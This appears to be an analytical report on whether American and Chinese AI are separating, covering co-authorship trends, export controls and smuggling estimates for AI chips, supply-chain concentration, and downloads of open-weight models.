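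OpenAlex's coverage of Chinese-language journals is still thin. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond openness*, looked for 1,987 leading Chinese-language journals in the database and found 734. It had only 24% of the articles from those 734.

These gaps probably affect the collaboration network less than they might seem to, because many of the missing papers likely have only Chinese authors and would not have been in it anyway. However, OpenAlex omitted every author after the first on 1,621 papers from CNKI, so some foreign co-authors may be missing. The citation network is more vulnerable, since a paper with only Chinese authors can still cite American work. Zheng and colleagues found that the rise and fall in China's output disappeared when they excluded papers from CNKI. Repeating the AI analysis without those papers would be a simple check on the trends.

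The collaboration data also end in 2021, so they cover most of the China Initiative but not the chip controls of October 2022 or the diplomatic groupings of 2025 and 2026. They may show only part of the effect of earlier policies, because researchers often start a project a year or more before they publish it, and the pandemic disrupted travel in 2020 and 2021. Testing whether the split has deepened since 2021 requires newer data, such as the Web of Science papers up to 2025 that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed.

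## Are American and Chinese AI researchers working together less?

American and Chinese AI researchers are working together less, relative to how much research they now produce. Their joint AI papers seem to have peaked in about 2019 and have since shrunk as a share of the total. It is less clear whether the number has kept falling, and a count at one leading conference showed little change between 2024 and 2025. In data up to 2024, China was still the strongest foreign partner of American AI researchers, according to *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025).

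Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million publications from 2000 to 2025, the longest recent series. They describe a Western-led network until 2009, China's rise from 2010 to 2016, peak collaboration from 2017 to 2021, and "strategic bifurcation" since 2022. In The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), lead author Marina Zhang says US-China collaboration peaked in 2019, which means the decline began about three years before the "strategic bifurcation" phase.

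The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a security think tank, also found that collaboration between the two countries peaked in 2019, but its finding covers 74 critical technologies, and AI is only a part of these. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* reports that nearly half of China's international collaborations involved American scientists in 2016, compared with slightly more than a quarter in the latest data.

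Other counts have pointed towards stability. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found that joint AI papers rose by about 3% from 2020 to 2021, when Japanese government analysts had reported a 5% fall in joint papers across all subjects. Will Knight's WIRED article *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think* (January 2026) reported that 134 of 4,497 papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had authors from both countries in 2024, and 141 of 5,290 did in 2025. The share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%, a difference small enough to be chance.

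Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, studied 13 top conferences over 25 years and found that the US-China pair accounted for about 12.4% of all collaboration between countries in 2020–2024, more than any other pair.

| Study | Data | Scope | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.4 million papers in Web of Science, 2000–2025 | AI | Joint papers and network position | Peak in 2019 |
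| ASPI | Over 7 million papers in Web of Science, 2005–2024 | 74 technologies | Joint papers relative to both countries' output | Peak in 2019, then back towards the 2005 level |
| ETO | Several databases, 2020–2021 | AI | Number of joint papers | Up about 3% |
| Li and colleagues | 106,622 conference papers, 2000–2024 | Five AI subfields | Share of author pairs that cross any border | Peak in 2010–2014 for most subfields |
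| WIRED | 9,787 NeurIPS papers, 2024–2025 | One conference | Share of papers that are joint | 3.0%, then 2.7% |

### Why the studies disagree

Sources disagree partly because some count joint papers and others measure their share of all papers. The two countries are closely linked, as The National's *Chart of the week* (2025) argued from an ETO total of more than 46,000 joint AI papers in a decade, but a ten-year total cannot show whether the link is weakening. Figures in *The Securitization of Science* (Wagner, 2026) imply that the number of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors, across all fields, rose from about 140,000 in 2018 to 230,000 in 2025. Over the same period, their share of all Chinese papers fell from 23% to 18%.

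ASPI adjusts for growth with a measure it calls collaboration intensity:

intensity = C / √(R₁ × R₂)

Here C is a fractional count of joint papers, and R₁ and R₂ are the two countries' research outputs. This measure has fallen more steeply since 2019 than C alone.

The adjustment is probably too small. If researchers chose partners at random, the number of joint papers would be proportional to R₁ × R₂ divided by world output, so intensity would be proportional to the geometric average of the two countries' world shares. China's share in ASPI's data grew from 13% in 2005 to nearly 40%. If the American share fell from 30% to 15% over the same period, the geometric average would have risen from about 20% to 24%. A return to the 2005 intensity would then mean that the ratio of observed to expected joint papers was about a fifth lower than in 2005.

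Collaboration may also look stronger at elite conferences than it is in AI research as a whole. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2024), in *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, found that joint papers reached five leading AI conferences more often than papers involving only one of the two countries. That advantage has grown in recent years. Collaboration could therefore hold steady at NeurIPS while declining in ordinary journals.

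AI may differ from other subjects too. In Wagner's data, the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell in every field after 2018, but only by 3 to 6 percentage points in computer science, engineering and several other technical fields, compared with 8 to 24 points in fields such as psychology, nursing and dentistry. Simon and Wagner (2025) earlier reported that US-China co-authorship dropped by some 20%, especially in sensitive engineering. The two results can both be right because the newer figures cover all of China's foreign partners. If a Chinese engineer replaces an American co-author with one from Pakistan, US-China co-authorship falls while the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors stays the same.

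Publication delays make it harder to tell when collaboration changed. A 2019 peak in journal papers could reflect decisions that researchers made in 2017. The delay is shorter at NeurIPS, where papers appear about seven months after submission.

Counting author pairs instead of papers can even create a trend. Li and colleagues found that the share of papers with authors in more than one country rose in most subfields, while the share of author pairs that cross a border has fallen since 2010–2014. They suspect that worsening US-China relations caused the fall. But teams also grew, from 2.5 to 4.5 authors per paper in the subfield they call AI. If one of three authors is foreign, two of the three possible pairs cross a border. If one of six is foreign, five of 15 do, so the share of pairs halves even though each paper has one foreign author.

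Their most dramatic figure also calls for caution. In machine learning, the share of author pairs that crossed a border fell to only 5% in 2020–2024, but the share of papers with industry authors also dropped sharply, to 11%. Missing affiliations in the database could explain both falls, while politics might explain the first but not obviously the second.

*From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) reports that a growing number of NeurIPS authors have two affiliations. WIRED's count may therefore include papers whose only link between the two countries is one author with affiliations in both.

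### How many joint papers should NeurIPS have?

A joint share of 2.7% is hard to interpret without a baseline. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 12,046 author entries from China, 9,058 from the United States, and between 455 and 1,120 from each of the next six countries. If the smaller contributors it leaves out supplied a tenth of all entries, China's share would be about 41% and the American share about 31%.

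The crudest baseline draws every author at random. The chance that a paper with n authors includes both countries is:

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ − (1 − u)ⁿ + (1 − c − u)ⁿ

Here c and u are the Chinese and American shares. For papers with five authors, the formula gives about 78%. This expectation is unrealistic because people mostly write papers with colleagues in their own laboratory, and for the same reason the test would probably show a deep split between California and Massachusetts.

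A fairer baseline holds the number of international papers fixed and assumes that authors from different countries pair up at random. Two authors drawn at random would come from different countries about 73% of the time, and from China and the United States about 26%. The US-China pair should therefore account for about 36% of international papers. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), a report on a Chinese index of AI research, puts international collaboration between institutions at 29.9%. If 30% of NeurIPS papers are international and each joins two countries, about 11% of all NeurIPS papers should be joint US-China work. The ratio of observed to expected joint papers is then 0.25.

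The result depends heavily on the 30% figure for international papers. If only 15% of the papers were international, the expected share would be about 5% and the ratio 0.5. In either case, researchers in the two countries work together much less than one would expect from how many there are. The estimate covers only 2025, so it can't show whether the gap has grown, and distance and language may explain part of the gap.

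Paper Copilot appears to count Hong Kong as part of China, since it doesn't list the territory separately even though the Chinese University of Hong Kong alone has 439 entries. WIRED may have classified it differently, which adds some uncertainty. The choice matters because Hong Kong supplied 7.7% of the papers at another AI conference in 2026, according to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026).

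### Students, laboratories and conferences

Researchers can also learn from each other without writing papers together. WIRED found that 292 of the 2025 NeurIPS papers with authors at Chinese institutions featured the transformer, a model design that Google researchers invented. Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, appeared in 63 papers with authors at American organisations. These counts show that researchers in each country draw on work from the other. However, citations between the two countries have also fallen further below the level that *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* predicts.

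Migration is probably the most important source of joint papers. AlShebli and colleagues followed AI scientists from 2000 to 2021 and found that the United States and China were each other's largest source of incoming scientists. They then compared these migrants with scientists who had not moved but had similar career lengths, numbers of papers and citations. In China, scientists who had come from the United States wrote 54% of their papers with US-based co-authors, against 3% for those who had not moved. In the United States, scientists who had come from China wrote 42% of their papers with China-based co-authors, against 1% for those who had not moved.

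These ties can last for years. Scientists who had moved to China still wrote roughly 36% of their papers with colleagues in the United States a decade later, down from 57% just after the move. For those who had moved to the United States, the share of papers written with colleagues in China rose from 45% to 51%. Some scientists may have moved because they already had contacts abroad, so migration may not account for the whole difference.

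Fewer moves today could therefore mean fewer joint papers well into the 2030s. *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the number of Chinese students in the United States has fallen steadily in recent years. Student numbers don't directly measure AI talent, and AlShebli and colleagues left out people who moved before publishing anything, as many students do. A computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that applicants from Tsinghua and Peking universities had become very hard to find, which fits the national trend but is only one person's experience.

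Collaboration through joint laboratories is harder to measure. Microsoft Research Asia, which Microsoft founded in Beijing in 1998, is among the most frequent industry collaborators in the conference papers that Li and colleagues studied. When its Beijing staff write a paper with researchers at Tsinghua, all the authors have Chinese addresses, although the laboratory belongs to an American company. A count based on addresses would miss this link, and wouldn't show its loss if Microsoft closed the laboratory.

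A dispute over access to conferences began in March 2026. The NeurIPS organisers published a handbook that seemed to exclude companies such as Huawei and SenseTime, because it linked to a broad database of entities under American sanctions. Four days later the organisers reversed the rule, apologised and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers. Chinese professional bodies had already called for a boycott and withdrawn travel funding. The China Association for Science and Technology kept its decision not to count NeurIPS 2026 papers when it assesses scientists. Comparing the observed-to-expected ratio at NeurIPS 2026 with the ratio at similar conferences that year could help show how the dispute affected collaboration.

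### Do the two countries do better work together?

Joint papers attract more citations, but collaboration may not be the cause. AlShebli and colleagues compared each joint paper with others from the same year that had the same team size and a last author (usually the head of the laboratory) at the same institution. Chinese-led papers with American co-authors received more citations throughout 2000–2021. American-led papers with Chinese co-authors had no citation advantage in the first decade but a significant one in the last five years.

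The advantage may reflect selection, since good researchers find foreign partners more easily and may save their most promising projects for those partnerships. AlShebli and colleagues tested part of this by comparing papers with the same last author, and the advantage remained. This comparison controls for differences between laboratory heads, but not between their students or projects. For example, a professor might send only the best student to work with a partner overseas.

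A joint paper may also have a larger audience because people in both countries know its authors. To check whether scholars were favouring work from their own country, the study removed American citations to American-led papers and Chinese citations to Chinese-led ones. The citation advantage again remained. But an American-led paper could still get extra citations from Chinese colleagues who knew its Chinese co-author. Counting only citations from third countries would be a better test.

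The United States may have more to lose than China from a split. Its most cited collaborations were with China, while China's papers with India, South Korea, Australia, Britain and Canada had more impact than its papers with the United States. AlShebli and colleagues describe this result as exploratory. Simon (2026) similarly argues that American research depends on openness and that restrictions may weaken it more than China's. Citations don't measure the harm from a technique that reaches a foreign military, so they can't settle the matter for people who support restrictions on security grounds.

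### Did the China Initiative cause the decline?

The American investigations of scientists that began in 2018 probably reduced some collaboration with China, but nobody has shown how much of the fall in AI collaboration they explain. The clearest evidence comes from the life sciences. According to AlShebli and colleagues, a study by Jia and colleagues found a marked drop in US-China collaboration after the investigations began. Researchers interviewed for that study said the investigations had made them reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026) reports that a 2025 study by Geng, Wu and Chen also found a substantial reduction in co-authorship, with effects that spread to other Western countries.

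For AI, the evidence that American policies reduced collaboration is mainly their timing. ASPI points out that the downturn coincided with the new policies and concludes that such policies are having an effect. But the pandemic also stopped most travel in 2020, and that year China's science ministry began encouraging scholars to publish in domestic journals, which may have reduced Chinese researchers' international work.

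Wagner argues that research-security policy failed to push scientists out of sensitive fields, citing the fact that collaboration held up best there. On this view, researchers gave up their less valuable partnerships and kept the ones that mattered most for their work. The pattern is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that China expanded its domestic health research especially quickly. Wagner makes no causal estimate and notes that there is no record of projects researchers were too afraid to start.

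Policy may affect joint grants sooner than joint papers. Britain's national research funder spent £112 million on joint projects with China in 2016 and £400,000 in 2022, yet ASPI found that British collaboration with China had levelled off rather than clearly declined. Either scientists found other funding or papers from earlier grants were still coming out.

A stronger study would compare American AI researchers who had Chinese partners before 2018 with similar researchers whose partners were in Europe. The pandemic affected both groups, so a larger fall in the Chinese partnerships would suggest a cause specific to China. The comparison still wouldn't separate the effects of the China Initiative from those of visa rules or Chinese policy. Science and Technology Daily's *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress* (2026) describes a bill that members of Congress introduced in May to stop American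 researchers from using federal funds for work with blacklisted Chinese entities, including co-authored papers. If Congress passed it, its effects might be easier to study, because researchers could compare federally funded projects with privately funded ones.

### Research that never becomes a paper

All these studies miss much of the research done by the companies that build the most capable models, because those companies keep it secret. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or training method. Company secrecy can also distort the measured rate of collaboration. Suppose researchers complete 1,000 projects, 30 of them joint, and publish them all. If companies then stop publishing 200 of the domestic projects, the joint share rises from 3% to 3.75%, even though the amount of collaboration has not changed.

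Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released models and described methods that American researchers now use, while the leading American developers reveal much less. Knowledge at the frontier may therefore flow more freely from China to the United States than in the other direction, and co-authorship data wouldn't show it. Staff moves between companies might be a better indicator of frontier exchange, if researchers could obtain reliable employment records.

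Even published work can be hard to find if its authors describe it cautiously. Wagner compared computer science papers from before and after 2018. The word "jamming" became 51% less common in papers with Chinese authors, while its use rose almost fivefold worldwide. But "drone" and "adversarial" became much more common in the Chinese papers, and sensitive terms as a group grew faster there than elsewhere, so this is weak evidence that researchers are disguising their work. If some are, a tracker that finds papers through search terms, such as ASPI's, would show collaboration falling when only the vocabulary had changed.

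## Is the supply of AI chips separating?

Chips are easier to track than ideas because companies have to make, ship and power them. Records show that the supply has partly separated. Chinese buyers get a much smaller share of their accelerators from the American company Nvidia than they did before the export controls, and a larger share from Chinese companies such as Huawei. But smuggling and renting chips offshore still link the two sides, and each needs materials or components that the other controls.

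### Four indicators

| Indicator | What it records | Recent figures for China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign share of accelerators bought | Location, at delivery | At least 34% of units in the first half of 2026 |
| Share of world compute | Ownership or location, depending on the database | About 5% by ownership, 10% by location |
| Upstream dependence | Location of suppliers | Three foreign companies dominate the fastest memory |
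| Use of rival chip software | Use | Few leading developers disclose training on Huawei chips |

A bloc's share of world compute measures its size, not its links with the other bloc. Researchers still need this share to work out how many chips each bloc would buy from the other if buyers ignored where the chips came from.

Ownership, location and use can give different answers for the same chip. Suppose the Chinese company Tencent uses an Nvidia chip, which it could obtain in four ways:

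| How Tencent gets the chip | Owner | Location | User |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buys it for a data centre in Shanghai | China | China | China |
| Buys it for a data centre in Malaysia | China | Malaysia | China |
| Rents it from a Malaysian cloud company | Malaysia | Malaysia | China |
| Buys it in Shanghai from a smuggler | Malaysia, on paper | China | China |

Only a record of use would count all four chips as Chinese, and nobody has a complete one.

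### What Chinese companies buy

Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to figures from the market-research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. Nvidia had 34% of the market, Huawei had 28%, and the next four Chinese suppliers had 19% between them. The remaining 19% went to smaller Chinese companies and any other foreign ones, so the total foreign share was between 34% and 53%.

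In October 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had held about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. That figure is his recollection, not a published count, and he may have meant share of revenue rather than units. He also said the share had since fallen to zero, which IDC's figures contradict. The decline is clearly large, but the evidence is not precise enough to describe it as a fall from 95% to 34%.

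Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Allowing for other Chinese chipmakers, and for foreign ones such as Google, Chinese companies probably supply about 5% of the world's new compute. If Chinese buyers ignored where chips were made, about 95% of their purchases would be foreign. The ratio of observed to expected foreign purchases is therefore roughly 0.36 to 0.56. This estimate is rough because it compares the number of chips bought in China with computing power worldwide.

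American buyers would get about 5% of their compute from Chinese chips if they ignored where chips were made, but the actual share is probably close to zero. In May 2025, the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend accelerators anywhere in the world could break American export rules.

Unit counts mislead because chips differ so much in power. Epoch converts them into "H100-equivalents", as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains:

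H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit operations per second / H100's peak)

On this scale, Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip designed for China, is worth about 0.15, Huawei's Ascend 950DT about 0.5, Nvidia's H200 about 1 and its newer B200 about 2.3. Nvidia accounted for 54% of the units that it and Huawei shipped, according to IDC. If all of Huawei's chips had been 950DTs, Nvidia's share of the two companies' combined computing power would have been 26% if all its own chips had been H20s, 70% if they had been H200s and 84% if they had been B200s.

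Few of the 678,000 chips can have been officially exported H200s. In mid-July the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). IDC's total may include weaker chips that need no licence, older stock or chips that arrived through unofficial channels. These have different implications for fragmentation, so a good indicator would list the models as well as the number of units.

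### Two governments can block a sale

A legal sale of an advanced Nvidia chip to a company in China needs the consent of both governments. The H20 chip shows why researchers should track each government's restrictions separately. In April 2025 the United States began to require a licence for the H20, which cut off sales. It lifted the restriction in July, but sales did not resume, mainly because China then restricted imports.

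The H200 ran into the same problem, and few had reached China by July 2026 although Washington had approved exports. That month Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some. Each had to say how many it wanted and why, and the total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of training chips while keeping self-sufficiency as its goal.

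ByteDance and Tencent received the first approved deliveries of H200 chips in August, but most of the chips they could buy under their American licences had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company was thought to be allowed up to 100,000 chips. By 17 November, Nvidia was assuming no revenue from data-centre compute in China in its forecast for the next quarter, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026).

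With two barriers, the number of legal sales depends on the tightest limit:

legal sales = the smallest of (demand, American licences, Chinese approvals)

If Chinese companies want 300,000 chips, Washington licenses 200,000 and Beijing approves 100,000, sales will be 100,000, and doubling the number of American licences would not raise them. It therefore makes little sense to attribute, for example, 60% of the decline in sales to American controls and 40% to Chinese guidance. American controls also influence Chinese guidance, because Beijing wants self-sufficiency partly in response to them.

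The United States widened its chip controls again in November with a rule on data centres abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The rule separately requires licences for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers. It took effect on 19 November, and companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or end the Chinese companies' access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

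Together, the two policies could leave Chinese companies with few places to use H200s. Beijing's approvals keep most of the chips off the mainland, and the American rule now makes it harder to use them abroad.

Supporters of the controls argue that large chip sales would quickly strengthen China. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if the United States exported three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than its own chipmakers could supply before 2028 or 2029. Nvidia has long argued that the controls hand the Chinese market to Huawei. Huawei's rapid growth in IDC's figures is consistent with that argument, but Beijing's own restrictions on Nvidia could also explain it.

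### How much of the world's compute does China have?

Estimates of China's share range from about 5% to 15%, mostly because they count different things at different times. The lowest comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which assigns chips to the companies that own them. Epoch's database of chip imports, updated on 12 November 2026, uses customs records and domestic production to estimate where chips ended up. The highest comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which compiled public information on more than 500 large systems.

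| China's share | Date | What was counted | Main omission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | Early 2025 | Known AI supercomputers, by location | Systems with no public record |
| Just over 5% | End of 2025 | Leading AI chips, by owner | Smuggled chips and rented offshore chips |
| About 8% | End of 2025 | As above, plus estimated smuggling | Rented offshore chips |
| About 10% | Chips since 2022 | AI chips, by location | Chips that Chinese companies use abroad |

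The 8% figure is the sum of the ownership figure and Epoch's central estimate of smuggling, about 3% of world compute. China's share would be about 7% using the low end of the smuggling estimate and 13% using the high end. The import database's 10% is well within that range. Customs records may also capture some smuggled chips, because China can record the arrival of a server that the exporting country never reported.

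The survey's date explains only part of China's 15% share. New computing capacity worldwide has been doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the world's total stock doubled between early 2025 and the end of that year and China added nothing, China's share would fall from 15% to 7.5%. China did add chips, so the 15% must also reflect which systems the survey found. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat Epoch's data on Chinese systems as a lower bound because coverage is limited and China discloses little. But the 15% could still be too high if the survey missed a larger proportion of compute elsewhere.

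Satellite images provide a separate check on what China has built. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, using images of new buildings and cooling equipment to estimate how much power the chips inside could use. It puts the site's capacity at 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 and 81,000 in August 2026. The August 2026 figure is only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

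Horinger records the chips' location and ownership, but not who uses them or what for. Satellite images don't show which chips are inside a building, so the estimate relies partly on company disclosures and on assumptions about how full the racks are.

### Smuggled, resold and rented chips

Smuggled chips may make up about a third of China's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had entered China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the upper end of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of it.

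Epoch reached this figure in two ways:

- The diversion method starts with chips that court cases and journalists say went missing from legitimate supply chains, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in all. Epoch assumes that investigators detect somewhere between 10% and 80% of smuggling, with a median of 25%. It also allows for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. The central estimate is 530,000.
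- The resale method multiplies the number of dealers in China by how many chips each sells, and then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own shipments. The central estimate is 700,000.

The two results can't be added together, because a smuggled chip usually leaves the supply chain and is later resold, so it would be counted twice. Their rough agreement is encouraging, but both depend heavily on guesses about what investigators missed. Two earlier estimates are also compatible with Epoch's, but the three are not independent, because Epoch's resale method builds on work from the Center for a New American Security, and the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the same work.

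AIAIAI.FYI reports a higher figure, citing data from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or roughly twice that with cooling and other equipment. The total could therefore represent about 2.1 million H100s if it counts only the chips' own power, or 1.1 million if it counts the power of whole data centres. The figure was also published almost a year after the end of the period Epoch's estimate covers, so the two estimates may not conflict.

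Trade records may also point to smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. But the gap could also come from ordinary accounting differences, since China may record where a server was made while Malaysia records the first place it was sent.

These hidden links can greatly change how separate the supply appears. Suppose China's recorded stock is 1.2 million H100-equivalents and half of it is foreign. Adding 660,000 smuggled foreign chips raises the foreign share from 50% to 68%. If a new control then stopped legal imports and smugglers replaced all of them, the official data would show a sharp break even though the same amount of compute was crossing between the blocs.

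Rented chips are even harder to count, because they never enter China and don't belong to a Chinese company. None of the estimates above includes them. The licence applications under the November rule could help, since data-centre companies would have to tell the US government about their Chinese customers. But some customers may hide their ownership, and the government may not publish the information. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond by training models in China and using offshore chips only to run them.

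### Why Nvidia may still dominate training

Chinese companies could buy most of their chips from Huawei and still train their best models on Nvidia's. The chips that train a large model must constantly exchange data. Inference is easier to split between groups of chips, because each group can serve different users.

DeepSeek's plans fit this division of work. The company intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia and use them only for inference, according to TechNode (2026). Each chip is equivalent to about half an H100, so together they would provide about 80,000 H100-equivalents, roughly as much as Horinger has now.

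Software gives Chinese developers one reason to stay with Nvidia. Most developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, its mature set of programming tools. Epoch AI describes the Chinese alternatives as unstable, poorly documented and prone to bugs, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Moving to Huawei means rewriting and retesting code, so developers who use CUDA remain tied to Nvidia after they buy its chips.

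AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows.

Direct evidence of which chips developers use is patchy. Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing platform that Nvidia has agreed to buy, searched technical reports and model descriptions for signs of the hardware used. Nvidia appeared most often. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, was the only notable laboratory whose training documents mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. For at least 40% of top models, the search found no sign of the hardware used.

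The missing 40% may differ from the rest. A Chinese developer that trained on smuggled Nvidia chips has a reason to keep quiet, while one that succeeded with Ascend might want to advertise it, so the published record could understate Nvidia's role. But it could also understate Ascend's, since DeepSeek has reportedly trained on Ascend chips without disclosing it in its technical reports. Asking developers which chip software they used for each stage of training would be more informative than counting chips, if enough of them answered.

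### Dependence upstream

The supply chain behind finished chips is more concentrated than the services that use them. Akimitsu calculates the HHI for each stage with data available in July 2026, and the scores generally rise from cloud computing towards raw materials. But Akimitsu uses companies' market shares for cloud computing and chips, and countries' shares for minerals. The last column uses countries' shares for every stage.

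| Stage | Leading supplier | Akimitsu's HHI | HHI by country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud computing | Three American firms, 63% together | 1,410 | At least 3,969 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, 57% | 4,174 | 6,682 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | At least 8,100 |
| Machines for printing the finest circuits | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Gallium | China, 99% | 9,804 | 9,804 |

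The gradient remains but is less steep. Cloud computing also looks much less competitive when one country's firms count as a single supplier, which matters if a government can order all of them to cut off a customer.

The main scores agree with the market shares behind them. Counterpoint Research puts HBM market shares at 57% for SK Hynix, 22% for Samsung and 21% for Micron, which give a score of 4,174. Synergy Research Group's cloud shares of 29%, 20% and 13% give 1,410, with smaller companies left out. The packaging score of 8,100 is 90 squared. It leaves out the other 10% of the market, which would add only 100 points even if one company held all of it. The US Geological Survey attributes about 99% of primary gallium production to China, which gives a score of 9,801.

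The largest supplier's share of AI chips depends on how it is measured. Akimitsu reports that a single firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators. This figure probably reflects sales revenue, which leaves out chips that companies design for themselves. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, most of it in chips of its own design. Those chips provided nearly a fifth of the world's total, so no other company could have supplied 86% of computing power.

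Supply can be highly concentrated without making a country dependent on a rival. Japan, for example, may depend on a South Korean memory company without worrying much about an embargo. Where the leading suppliers are located matters more for fragmentation. Those of memory, packaging and chipmaking machines are in countries that work closely with the United States, while China leads in refining several minerals. Rhodium Group finds a similar division, with China dominant in raw materials and the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors.

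Two blocs can stop trading finished chips and still depend on each other. Suppose bloc B buys all 100 of its accelerators from bloc A in the first year. Five years later, it buys 20 and makes 80, but all 80 contain memory from A. The foreign share of finished accelerators has fallen from 100% to 20%, yet A can still disrupt the supply of all 100. A's factories may also still use metals refined in B.

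Huawei's position resembles bloc B's. IDC counts its chips as Chinese, but Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. Epoch also traced chips through the wider economy and found that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply disruptions.

The United States depends on China for gallium in a different way. A change in an input's price affects the cost of a product in proportion to the input's share of that cost:

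percentage change in product cost = input's share of cost × percentage change in input price

A gallium shortage is a greater danger to manufacturers than a high gallium price. If gallium makes up 0.1% of a component's cost, doubling its price raises that cost by only 0.1%, but a manufacturer that can't get any gallium may have to stop production.

China has already tested this leverage. It began to require export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply. It suspended the ban in late 2025. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue nevertheless rose 110% in the year to October 2026, so there was no obvious shortage of accelerators. But stockpiles and purchases through third countries can cover a gap for a while, so the dependence could still cause harm. A full measure of upstream dependence would include how many months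 existing stocks would last and how long a new refinery would take to build, as well as China's 99% share.

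## Do the blocs build on and use the same models?

AI models cross borders more easily than the chips that train them, because they don't have to be physically shipped. So far the blocs share many models. Researchers outside China increasingly use Chinese open-weight models, and researchers in China still rely heavily on American ones. But researchers in China are turning to Chinese models much faster than researchers elsewhere. Companies and governments also restrict access to models.

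Measuring this requires keeping four questions apart:

| Question | Usual evidence | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who makes the models? | Developers' headquarters | Whether anyone abroad uses them |
| Who can reach them? | Bans and access tests | Whether people want them |
| Who uses them? | Downloads, text processed, website visits | Usually the user's country |
| Who builds on them? | Records of derivative models and copied code | Adaptations that companies keep private |

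The same model can count toward different countries depending on how models are classified. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Llama-70B by training Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, on the outputs of its own R1 model. It is Chinese if models are classified by developer, but could count as American if derivative models are classified by the model they were built on.

### Downloads, derivatives and tokens

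*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, including those by software, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. A year earlier, American models had led Chinese ones by 177 million to 97 million. China's share of these models' downloads rose from 29% to 56% over that year.

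Download counts don't measure how many people use a model. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including those from automated software tests, while a company that downloads a model once may serve it to a million customers. Small models dominate the totals because they take little computing power to run and test. Alibaba's Qwen family, which includes many small models, accounts for 942 million of the Chinese downloads.

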